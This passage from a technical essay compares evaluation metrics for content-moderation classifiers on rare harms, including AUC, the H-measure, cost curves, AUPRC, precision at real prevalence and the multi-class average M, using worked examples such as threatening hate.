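| Loss of A | 45 | 27 |
| Loss of B | 27 | 120 |

Comparing AUCs amounts to comparing A's 45 with B's 120. B has the lower loss if the evaluator applies A's implied costs to both classifiers, but A has the lower loss if the evaluator applies B's.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...*, make the same argument without mentioning costs. They treat scores as probabilities and ask which probability threshold the operator is likely to use. An operator cannot rationally expect to use a threshold of 0.9 for one classifier and rule it out for another, yet the AUC averages over different thresholds for each classifier.

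Hand's proof covers two classes. M is an average of two-class AUCs, so the objection applies to every pair of categories. The implied costs can differ between pairs as well as between classifiers.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one cost distribution for every classifier:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 L_{\min}(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $L_{\min}(c)$ is the classifier's lowest possible loss at cost c. $L_{\max}$ is the same average for a classifier with useless scores, whose operator can do no better than flag everything when c is below the prevalence and nothing when it is above. H is 0 for useless scores and 1 for perfect separation. An H of 0.3 means that the classifier's average loss is 30% lower than that of a useless one.

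The result depends on w(c). Hand recommends that researchers choose a distribution based on their knowledge of the problem, and also report H with a standard distribution so that others can compare results. His proposed standard is the Beta(2,2) distribution, w(c) = 6c(1 − c), which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. He prefers it to a uniform distribution because few people would consider a c of one in a billion as likely as a c of one half, but he describes the exact choice as arbitrary.

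Beta(2,2) is a poor fit for rare harms. Under it, a miss is equally likely to cost less or more than a false alarm, and cost ratios above 100 get only 0.03% of the weight. Researchers with very unbalanced data complained, including one whose data had a prevalence of 0.00032, almost the same as that of threatening hate in the example. In response, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed Beta(π₁ + 1, π₀ + 1) as the new standard. It peaks at c = π₁, where missing every positive costs as much as flagging every negative. For threatening hate, that is a cost ratio of 3,332.

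With the new weighting, H is about 0.13 for B and 0.004 for A, which reverses their order by AUC. But this doesn't establish which classifier is better, because the new distribution is so wide that the position of its peak hardly matters. At a prevalence of 0.03%, half of its weight is still on cost ratios below 2.4 and only about 2% is on ratios above 100. A team that thinks a missed threat is thousands of times worse than a false alarm should prefer A, even though its standard H is lower.

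Hand and Anagnostopoulos provide a way to enter such a belief. The user gives a best guess for c and a number k that expresses certainty, and the weighting becomes

$$\text{Beta}\big((k-2)c+1,\ (k-2)(1-c)+1\big)$$

The standard version uses k = 3. With a best guess of 1/101 (a cost ratio of 100) and k = 1,000, about 95% of the weight falls on cost ratios between 55 and 185, so H is a useful summary for a team that roughly knows its costs.

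The hmeasure package for R calculates H. Its guide, *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024), compares two classifiers on medical data. The classifiers make 49 and 50 errors on 221 patients, but their H values are 0.48 and 0.37, because H also depends on performance at other thresholds. The package can also plot the cost distribution that each classifier's AUC implies. Its "severity ratio" is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a miss, so if a miss is 100 times as costly as a false positive, the ratio has to be entered as 0.01.

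### The reply of Flach and colleagues

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) wrote the main reply to Hand, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's algebra but reject the second step, which assumes that operators always choose the best threshold. Many users have never heard of ROC analysis, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next.

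Their alternative is to choose the cost and the threshold independently. Draw c uniformly between 0 and 1, then pick a message at random and use its score as the threshold. With costs scaled to add up to 2, so that the loss is comparable with an error rate, the expected loss is

$$2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi_0^2+\pi_1^2}{2}$$

The second term depends only on prevalence, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss. The cost distribution is uniform for every classifier, which removes the inconsistency Hand objected to. The formula is close to Hand and Till's 2001 result on the average proportion correct at randomly chosen thresholds.

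For rare harms, however, the AUC barely affects the loss given by the formula. At a prevalence of 0.03%, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.925 reduces the expected loss only from 0.499820 to 0.499745, and a perfect classifier would still have a loss of 0.499700. Nearly all the loss comes from the random threshold. The threshold is the score of a randomly chosen message, which is almost always harmless and ranks near the middle on average, so the classifier flags about half of all traffic on average.

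Flach and colleagues also give a version that combines prevalence and cost into a single number, the skew:

$$z = \frac{\pi_1 c_{FN}}{\pi_1 c_{FN} + \pi_0 c_{FP}}$$

If the skew z, rather than c, is uniform, the expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4 at any prevalence. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.925 then lowers the loss from 0.35 to about 0.29, which looks like a much more meaningful improvement. But a uniform skew is a strong assumption about costs when the harm is rare. For threatening hate, it puts half the weight on cost ratios above 3,332. The thresholds also still come from random messages, so the classifier flags about half the traffic on average.

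In 2013 Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted that this interpretation is coherent but called it inappropriate, because it treats flagging almost everyone as no less likely than flagging almost no one. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in two million, where nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population.

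The reply rebuts the charge that the AUC must use a different standard for each classifier. Both sides also agree that the AUC is a sound measure of how well scores separate positives from negatives. They still disagree about its relevance, and on rare harms Hand has the stronger case, since no moderation team can act on half of its traffic.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos say the AUC is also coherent when the operator can flag only a fixed share of items, as in a screening programme with limited staff. Many moderation queues work like this. But the AUC then averages over all possible shares, and the relevant ones are tiny. If reviewers can check 1,180 messages per million, B finds 180 of the 300 threats and A finds about three. A finds more threats than B only when the team can review more than about 6.6% of all traffic.

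### Cost curves

An evaluator can also plot the loss at every cost ratio instead of averaging it. The cost curve, introduced by Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, plots expected loss against the skew z, with the loss scaled so that getting every decision wrong gives 1. The plot accounts for prevalence, so the same curve applies to platforms with different amounts of harm.

Each operating point on the ROC plot becomes a straight line on the cost plot. The line starts on the left at the false-positive rate and ends on the right at the miss rate (1 − TPR). A's middle corner becomes a line from 0.10 down to 0.05, and B's becomes a line from 0.001 up to 0.40. Flagging nothing gives a line from 0 to 1, and flagging everything gives a line from 1 to 0. A classifier's cost curve follows its lowest line at each value of z.

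The lines for A's and B's middle corners cross at z = 0.22, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 943 for threatening hate. A ratio of 100 is at z = 0.03, near the left edge. There B's loss is 0.013, compared with 0.029 for flagging nothing and 0.099 for A's middle corner. A reader can see where each classifier is better and by how much without having to draw equal-cost lines, as a ROC plot would require.

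Flach and colleagues point out that H is closely related to the area under the cost curve. H uses c on the horizontal axis instead of z, and a Beta distribution instead of a uniform one. They call these variations small, although they acknowledge that the resulting measures can select different models. For a rare harm the effect is large:

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.925 | 0.80 | A |
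| Area under the cost curve (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.143 | A |
| H with Beta(2,2) | under 0.0001 | 0.026 | B |
| H with the later weighting | 0.004 | 0.13 | B |

A does better on the area under the cost curve because a uniform skew puts most of the weight on cost ratios in the thousands. B does better on H because both of H's standard weightings concentrate on ratios close to 1. Neither summary is very informative for a team whose cost ratio is 100 or 500, so the full cost curve is safer than either.

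### When costs are known only roughly

Researchers have recently tried to avoid these defaults by averaging over a limited range of costs. Flores and colleagues sort evaluation problems by whether the operator decides on each item separately or has a fixed number of places to fill, and by whether the threshold is known in advance. They recommend the AUC only when the operator has a fixed number of places to fill and that number is uncertain. For separate decisions with an uncertain threshold, which they consider the most common situation, they recommend measures based on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities.

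The simplest of these is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). For calibrated scores it equals the average minimum loss when c is uniform between 0 and 1. That range has the same fault as Beta(2,2) for rare harms, since half of it assumes that a miss is cheaper than a false alarm. Flores and colleagues therefore average only over values of c between two limits, a and b:

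$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Big[\text{mean}\,(y-\text{clip}(s))^2 - \text{mean}\,(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\Big]$$

In this formula, y is the outcome, s is the score, and "clip" raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. Computing its value requires only two ordinary Brier scores.

They tested the idea on breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about whether doctors should offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, thresholds that correspond to cost ratios between about 59 and 32. Of the four models they compared, one adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score covered only the range of thresholds that doctors use, the same model did best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. The choice of range can therefore reverse a ranking, though this reversal is less surprising than it looks because they had adjusted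 the winning model for a threshold inside that range.

A rough range for the cost ratio may be enough to choose between A and B. If a team is confident that its ratio is between 50 and 200, B has the lower expected cost throughout that range, so the team doesn't need to average over it. A range of 500 to 2,000 includes the break-even point, so the team would have to weight the possible ratios or narrow the range.

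Medical researchers often use a related measure called net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative cost. At a cost ratio of 100, B's 180 true positives minus 1/100 of its 1,000 false positives give a net benefit of 170 per million messages. B is therefore as useful as a tool that found 170 threats with no false alarms. A's middle corner has a net benefit of about −715, so it is worse than flagging nothing. Net benefit may be the easiest form of expected cost to explain to people who set moderation policy.

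All the averages over costs in this group assume that scores are probabilities. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) shows that its scaled score reduces to Hand's H measure when the scores are calibrated, and also penalises miscalibration when they are not. H can use any scores because it assumes the operator will find the best threshold for each cost.

These measures are still uncommon. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or similar measures.

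### More than two categories

The H-measure has no established multi-class extension comparable to M. Hand and Anagnostopoulos described an extension to more than two classes as "an ongoing project" in 2021, and none appears to have been published since. Flores and colleagues also leave the multi-class case to future work. Extending the measure is difficult because a cost distribution for two classes covers a single number, c, while one for four categories would have to cover 12 costs at once.

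Expected cost extends easily to more than two categories if someone supplies the costs. The evaluator fills in a table with the cost of every possible decision for every true category, looks up the cost of each decision on the test set, and takes the average. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that speech-processing researchers have widely adopted this measure, including for the regular evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks in which the system makes a decision. The paper also advises against averaging two-class measures such as F1 over categories, because the average treats one decision among several categories as separate detection problems.

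That criticism is weaker for a multi-label service such as OpenAI's, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category. The evaluator can calculate the expected loss for each category with the two-class formula and add up the results. For 13 categories, this requires 26 costs instead of 182, as long as the costs of errors in different categories are additive.

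## The case for measuring precision at real prevalence

An evaluator who cannot supply even those 26 costs can still measure precision, the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. Reviewers see the flagged messages, and most users notice a moderation system only when it removes something they wrote. Neither group sees the hundreds of thousands of harmless messages that the classifier correctly leaves alone and that keep the false-positive rate low. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) therefore favours precision-recall curves over ROC curves when flagged items go straight to people with limited resources to process them. Precision does not count missed threats, so it must be reported with recall.

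### From error rates to precision

Let π be a category's prevalence, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

The numerator is the share of all messages that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not. As with expected cost, only the prevalence π has to come from real traffic.

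Suppose a classifier catches 90% of threatening hate, or 270 of the 300 threats in a million messages. Its precision depends heavily on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,997 | 2.6% | 0.9450 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21% | 0.9495 |
| 0.027% | 270 | 50% | 0.9499 |

Each value in the AUC column is the area under an ROC curve made of two straight lines that meet at the operating point. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine in ten false alarms and makes precision eight times as high. At 30 seconds per message, the reviewers' queue shrinks from 86 hours of work to 11. But the AUC rises by only 0.0045, because the corner of the curve moves left by less than a hundredth of the plot's width.

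Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, suggest plotting precision against prevalence for a fixed operating point. Their hypothetical classifier has 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as B's middle corner for threatening hate. Its precision is 86% at a prevalence of 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 15% at 0.03%.

Precision also determines how much more a miss must cost than a false alarm for using the classifier to be better than flagging nothing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier raises 37 false alarms for each threat it finds, so a miss must cost more than 37 times as much as a false alarm. At 0.1%, the break-even ratio is 3.7. A team can judge whether a miss costs more than that without specifying an exact cost ratio.

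### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and AUPRC is the area under it. A common way to calculate AUPRC is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive. In the earlier toy case, the three positives rank first, third and fourth out of seven items. The precision values are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. With a thousand copies of each negative, the AUC stays at 0.83 but the AUPRC falls to 0.335.

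Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives in the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the values 0.5 for a balanced set and 0.09 for one with ten negatives per positive. For threatening hate in real traffic, the chance level is 0.0003, so an AUPRC of 0.3 would be a thousand times the chance level. On a balanced set, the same AUPRC would be about as bad as possible, since ranking every negative above every positive still gives 0.31.

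Software can also miscalculate AUPRC by joining distant points on the curve with straight lines. As the threshold drops, false positives can rise linearly with true positives, but precision follows a curve because it is a ratio. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the classifier's only known operating point has 2% recall and perfect precision. Drawing straight lines gives an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct value is 0.031.

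The dependence on prevalence can change which classifier wins. Here are the AUPRCs of A and B for threatening hate, calculated from the same two ROC curves as before:

| Positives in the test set | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 0.03% | 0.003 | 0.09 |

A ranks above B when more than about 30% of the test items are positive and below B otherwise, although their AUCs stay at 0.925 and 0.80. Brabec and colleagues demonstrate the same kind of reversal and warn that researchers could exploit it by choosing the prevalence that favors their own method. AUPRC is associated with rare positives, but a team that reports it on a balanced test set is measuring performance where positives are common.

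### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published an AUPRC for each category of its omni-moderation model in June 2026, from tests on text that it ran in September 2024:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 |
| violence | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| self-harm | 0.841 |
| harassment | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| hate | 0.790 |
| illicit | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | 0.725 |
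| hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| harassment/threatening | 0.637 |

The table doesn't establish that the model recognises sexual content much better than threats, because OpenAI's document leaves out the share of positives in each category. A classifier whose ROC curve has its corner at 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have an AUPRC of 0.950 on a test set with 43% positives and 0.637 on one with 2.5% positives. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore produce the whole range in the table.

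All seven subcategories also score lower than their parent categories. Threatening harassment may be harder to recognise than harassment in general, but a subcategory normally has fewer positives than its parent, which would lower its AUPRC even if it were no harder to recognise.

A developer also can't apply these AUPRC figures to real traffic, because AUPRC changes with prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.03%, the classifier whose ROC curve has its corner at a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would have an AUPRC of 0.024. Converting an AUPRC to another prevalence requires the error rates along the whole curve, and OpenAI gives only the area.

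Comparisons within one category are safer. OpenAI says adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier model raised its average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. If both figures come from the same test set, that is a real improvement.

To see which harms the model separates best, an evaluator can recalculate every category's precision at one standard prevalence. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, traces this "normalized precision" to research on recognising objects in images, where some kinds of object are much more common than others. A platform estimating the size of its review queue needs each category's own prevalence instead.

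### The argument for precision-recall curves

Davis and Goadrich showed that two algorithms for detecting cancer looked similar and nearly perfect on a ROC plot, while the precision-recall plot showed a clear gap between them and a lot of room for improvement. They also proved that one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve is too. At equal recall, both classifiers have the same number of true positives, so the one with fewer false positives has higher precision and a lower false-positive rate.

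So AUC and AUPRC can disagree only when the curves cross, as those of A and B do. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the other has an AUC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The ranking with the lower AUC places over half the positives near the very top.

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.8, one of which placed more positives near the top of the ranking. At 50% recall, the other classifier produced 160 false positives on a test set with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. With 10,000 negatives, it produced 1,600, and its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC plot was the same for both test sets, but the precision-recall plot showed the fall in precision and which classifier did better near the top.

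They then compared five tools for finding microRNA genes, on a test set in which 0.8% of the items were positive. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, at 0.886, with an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of only 0.772 but the highest AUPRC, at 0.106. So the choice between AUC and AUPRC changed which tool ranked first on real data, but the right tool for a biologist would still depend on how many candidate genes the laboratory could check.

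Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that people distrust the ROC curve on such data because they misinterpret it. A ROC curve that stays the same when negatives are added is working as intended. It is a mistake to infer high precision from a high AUC, but that mistake does not affect which of two classifiers has the higher AUC.

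### The reply of McDermott and colleagues

The most detailed attack on AUPRC is by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They reject the common claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Their argument starts by writing the two areas in the same form. Pick a random positive and use its score, t, as the threshold. Let F(t) be the false-positive rate at that threshold and q(t) the share of all items that score above it. Then

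$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

The second line holds because (1 − π)F/q is the share of flagged items that are false alarms, or 1 minus precision. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the two lines differ only in the division by q(t). Since q(t) is tiny near the top of the ranking, false alarms there lower the AUPRC a lot, while the same number further down hardly affects it.

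McDermott and colleagues express this as a theorem about correcting single mistakes, where a mistake is a negative ranked immediately above a positive and correcting it means swapping the two. They state that every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, but swaps higher in the ranking always raise the AUPRC more.

The part about the AUC is right, but the part about AUPRC has exceptions. Suppose a classifier ranks eight items, from highest score to lowest, as four harmless, two harmful, one harmless and one harmful. The AUPRC is 0.303. Swapping the fourth and fifth items raises it to 0.319, but swapping the seventh and eighth raises it more, to 0.321, even though they are lower in the ranking.

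The exception arises because a swap changes q(t) as well as F(t), which the proof overlooks. If the j-th positive moves up from rank k + 1 to rank k, the precision at that positive rises from j/(k + 1) to j/k, a gain of

$$\frac{j}{k(k+1)}$$

The gain is smaller at lower ranks, but larger when there are more positives above that point. The theorem holds whenever precision doesn't rise as you move down the ranking, which is usually true of a good classifier, except perhaps among the first few items.

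The tendency the theorem describes is very strong when a harm is rare. If a classifier has found 180 of the 300 threats by about rank 1,180 and 285 by about rank 100,000, a correction at the first rank adds roughly 4,600 times as much to the AUPRC as one at the second, though both raise the AUC equally.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUC for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used, and when misses are much worse than false alarms, because operators will then set low thresholds. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse error and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests.

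The advice about serious misses is doubtful for moderation. Even when a miss is weighted 500 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best option in the earlier example was B's middle corner, which flags only about 0.1% of messages. Because harmful messages are rare, the useful thresholds stay near the top of the ranking, so rarity does matter when choosing a measure.

AUPRC still isn't the right summary, because it averages precision over every level of recall. Nearly all of B's AUPRC comes from recall below 60%. To catch 90% of threats, A has to flag about 95,000 messages per million and B about 750,000. A's precision at that recall is 0.28% and B's is 0.04%, although B's AUPRC is more than thirty times A's. Neither classifier would be usable at that recall, but the example shows that AUPRC can favor the classifier with lower precision at the recall a platform requires.

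### Groups with less harm

McDermott and colleagues also argue that AUPRC can lead developers to neglect groups in which positives are rarer. On a social network, these might be speakers of a language in which threats are less common. Calibrated scores for such a group are mostly low, so its mistakes fall in the part of the ranking that has little effect on AUPRC. They state in their third theorem that, as the group's prevalence approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only the other group. The proof relies on the theorem about swaps, so it has the same gap.

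The simulations give more direct support. They used two groups, with 5% and 1% positives, and repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly, each time keeping the shuffle with the best overall AUC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUC improved ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group.

Results on real data were weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public data sets about income, reoffending, bar exams and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and race. The bias towards the group with more positives grew with the difference in prevalence, but the results were mixed where that difference was small. All of these outcomes are much more common than threatening hate. A moderation team could check for this bias by measuring recall for each language at the threshold in use.

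### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that call AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite nothing in support, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation is Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves but did not say the area under them is a better way to choose a model.

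Recent work still makes this claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare classes, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, calls the precision-recall curve "often more informative" when one class is rare, because a low false-positive rate can hide a large number of false alarms. This is a good reason to report precision at real prevalence, but it doesn't imply that we should choose between models by the area under the precision-recall curve.

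### Precision at a chosen recall

A simpler option is to fix the recall that the task requires and report precision there. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which eleven teams built classifiers to find early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The main measure was precision at 90% recall. The winning classifier had an AUC of 0.920 and a precision of 32% on the full test set, where about 12% of the images were positive. When the organisers resampled the positives to get 100 negatives for each positive, which they considered closer to real practice, its precision fell to 3.5%.

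The precision formula predicts almost the same fall. A precision of 32% with 7.2 negatives per positive implies 3.3% with 100 negatives per positive.

The ranking of the teams also depended on the measure. At the 100:1 ratio, the winner had the highest precision at 90% recall, but another team had the highest AUPRC, at 0.532. No team's precision at 90% recall reached 4%, even though an AUPRC above 0.5 sounds respectable for such a rare condition. Most harm categories in moderation are rarer than the condition was at this ratio.

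### What moderation benchmarks report

Recent moderation benchmarks tend to report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. At their middle corners for threatening hate, A has an F1 of 0.93 and B has one of 0.75 on a balanced test set. In real traffic, A's F1 falls to 0.006 and B's to 0.24.

There are two ways to combine F1 across categories. Micro F1 is calculated from the total true positives, false positives and misses across all categories, so common categories dominate. Macro F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, so rare categories have the same weight as common ones, much as pairs do in M.

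Micro and macro F1 can differ widely. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on posts that often break several rules at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro F1 of 0.79 but a macro F1 of 0.54. Insults make up 30% of the labels in that test, while the five rarest categories together make up about 10%. Those five have five-twelfths of the weight in macro F1, so a model that is good at detecting insults but poor at detecting drug abuse or disability violations scores much lower on macro F1 than on micro F1.

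Neither score is a good guide to precision in use. In this part of the benchmark, 980 of the 1,400 posts (70%) are harmful. Most models scored well on a separate measure of whether they leave harmless posts alone, often above 0.93. But a model that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless messages would raise almost 70,000 false alarms per million messages if nearly all of them were harmless. The 420 harmless posts are also too few to measure the false-positive rates that matter for rare harms. At a rate of 0.1%, a model would be expected to flag fewer than one of them.

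Other evaluations give precision and recall for each category, which is more useful if the reader gets all the values. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises its moderation system's results on posts about conflict between men and women as precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1%. These are the best figures for any category. A platform worried about serious harms would look first at the lowest recall in any category, because an average can hide a category that the system mostly misses. It would also need the false-positive rate, because a system that flags everything has perfect recall in every category.

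### Systems that return no scores

AUPRC, AUC and M all require scores that rank items, but a language model used as a moderator often outputs only a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the evaluator can see the probabilities the model assigned to those two words, the probability of "unsafe" divided by the sum of both can serve as a score. The evaluator can then vary the threshold to calculate AUPRC. This works for models that a team runs on its own computers, such as Llama Guard, but many commercial services return only text. Dong and colleagues asked for answers in a fixed format that listed the violations, which is enough to calculate F1 but not to rank items.

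Lu and colleagues' system has no classifier score either. It finds up to 16 similar labeled posts, takes a vote among those that are similar enough, and returns the label with the most votes. The vote count could serve as a rough score, although many posts would tie.

Standard software will still calculate an "AUC" from yes-or-no answers. With only one operating point, the result is (1 + T − F)/2, the average of the share of positives flagged (T) and the share of negatives not flagged (1 − F). It doesn't show how the system would rank two flagged items or behave at another threshold. For a service like this, the evaluator can measure T and F for each category, then calculate precision at the platform's prevalence, or expected cost if the platform can state its error costs.

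## Whether equal weight for every pair hides serious errors

When a service returns scores, an evaluator can calculate M, the average AUC over all pairs of categories. M gives the same weight to separating threatening hate from safe messages as to separating it from harassment, although leaving a threat online is worse than sending it to the wrong reviewer.

### How few pairs involve safe content

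With K harm categories and a safe category there are K + 1 categories, which form K(K + 1)/2 pairs. Safe content appears in K of them, so its share of the pairs is

$$\frac{K}{K(K+1)/2} = \frac{2}{K+1}$$

In the four-category example, K is 3 and the share is half. With OpenAI's 13 categories, it is 13 of 91 pairs, or 14%. The other 78 pairs measure how well the classifier tells one harm from another.

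Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.99 on all 91 pairs, and then something goes wrong:

| Failure | M | Average of the 13 safe pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| one harm against safe falls to 0.60 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| one harm against another harm falls to 0.60 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| all 13 harms against safe fall to 0.80 | 0.963 | 0.800 |

At an AUC of 0.60, a safe message outscores a harmful one in 40% of comparisons, so the classifier detects that harm little better than chance. Yet M falls by only 0.004, which most readers of a results table would ignore. M falls by the same amount when the classifier confuses two kinds of harm to the same degree. Even if every harm becomes much harder to tell from safe content, M stays above 0.96.

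M can fall even less, because each pair's value averages two AUCs, one for each category's score. An operator who sets a threshold on the hate score depends on how well that score separates hate from safe messages. If only the AUC for that separation falls to 0.60, M is 0.988.

This could easily happen with OpenAI's model. It returns a score for each harm but none for "safe", so the evaluator has to construct one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first moderation model of that name, uses the highest category score as an overall harm score, and the evaluator could subtract that score from 1 to get a safe score. A hateful message with a useless hate score but a high violence score would still get a low safe score.

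Hand and Till designed M to avoid stating costs, and it does so within each pair. But weighting all pairs equally is a judgement that every confusion matters equally. An evaluator who disagrees can count each safe pair w times, although any choice of w is subjective, including w = 1. With 13 harms, safe pairs then have a share of w/(w + 6) in the average. If w = 6, their share is half, and the failure of all 13 safe pairs lowers the average to 0.895 instead of 0.963.

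### More categories, higher M

The number of categories is a policy decision, and M can rise with it, as in Hand and Till's artificial case of classes spaced one standard deviation apart along a line. Two classes that are k steps apart have an AUC of Φ(k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. There are c − k such pairs among c classes, so

$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{c-1}(c-k)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

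This gives 0.81 for three classes, between the earlier figures of 0.76 for two and 0.88 for five. It gives 0.95 for 14 classes, the number in OpenAI's scheme with "safe" added. Neighbouring classes overlap as much as before, with an AUC of 0.76, but they now make up only 13 of the 91 pairs. Real harm categories don't lie along a line, but a taxonomy that ranges from shoplifting advice to graphic violence also contains many easy pairs.

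### One-versus-rest AUC hides a different error

One-versus-rest AUC compares a category with all other messages together. It seems to solve the problem, since most other messages are safe. To see what it measures, pick a random message from outside category i. It belongs to category j with probability $p_j/(1-p_i)$, where p is a category's share of the test set. The AUC for category i is therefore a weighted average of the pairwise values for its own score:

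$$A(i\,|\,\text{rest}) = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,A(i\,|\,j)$$

For threatening hate in the million messages, safe content has 993,300/999,700 of the weight, or 99.4%. Harassment has 0.55% and self-harm 0.09%. The next table starts from AUCs of 0.99 everywhere and lets the threatening-hate score fail against one other category:

| The threatening-hate score falls to 0.60 against | M | One-versus-rest AUC for threatening hate | One-versus-rest average, four categories |
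|---|---|---|---|
| safe messages | 0.958 | 0.602 | 0.893 |
| harassment | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

One-versus-rest AUC exposes the failure against safe messages and conceals the failure against harassment. M treats the two alike.

The earlier three-class example from Yang and colleagues involves a concealed error. In moderation terms, the test set is 50% harassment, 45% safe messages and 5% threatening hate. Classifier C separates every pair perfectly, except that its harassment score does not distinguish harassment from threatening hate (an AUC of 0.5). Classifier D is also perfect, except that its harassment score has an AUC of 0.8 between harassment and safe messages. The one-versus-rest average is 0.983 for C and 0.940 for D (the paper prints 0.933, but its formula gives 0.940). M instead ranks D above C.

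With these labels, a platform might well prefer C, although Yang and colleagues call it obviously bad, which is reasonable for abstract classes. C's harassment score is high for both threats and harassment, but this does little damage because its threatening-hate score still distinguishes the threats. D confuses safe messages with harassment, so it will either remove harmless posts or miss abuse.

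Failing to separate two harms can be serious, though, when it affects the score for the rarer one. Suppose a threatening-hate score separates threats perfectly from safe and self-harm messages but no better than chance from harassment. Its one-versus-rest AUC is still 0.997, because harassment is a tiny share of the negatives. But harassment outnumbers threatening hate by 18 to one, so to catch 270 of the 300 threats, the platform would also have to flag about 4,950 harassment messages. Only 5% of the queue would be threats, and a team that alerts the police to threats could not use this classifier.

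One-versus-rest AUC also depends on how common each category is in the test set. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this is true even when every category has equal weight in the final average, because class imbalance changes the make-up of "the rest". In the data of Inan and colleagues, 89 of 13,997 prompts are about suicide and self-harm. Safe prompts make up 52% of the remainder and criminal planning 28%, so an AUC for self-harm on those data reflects confusion with other harms much more than one on real traffic would. If all categories are equally common in the test set, the one-versus-rest average equals M.

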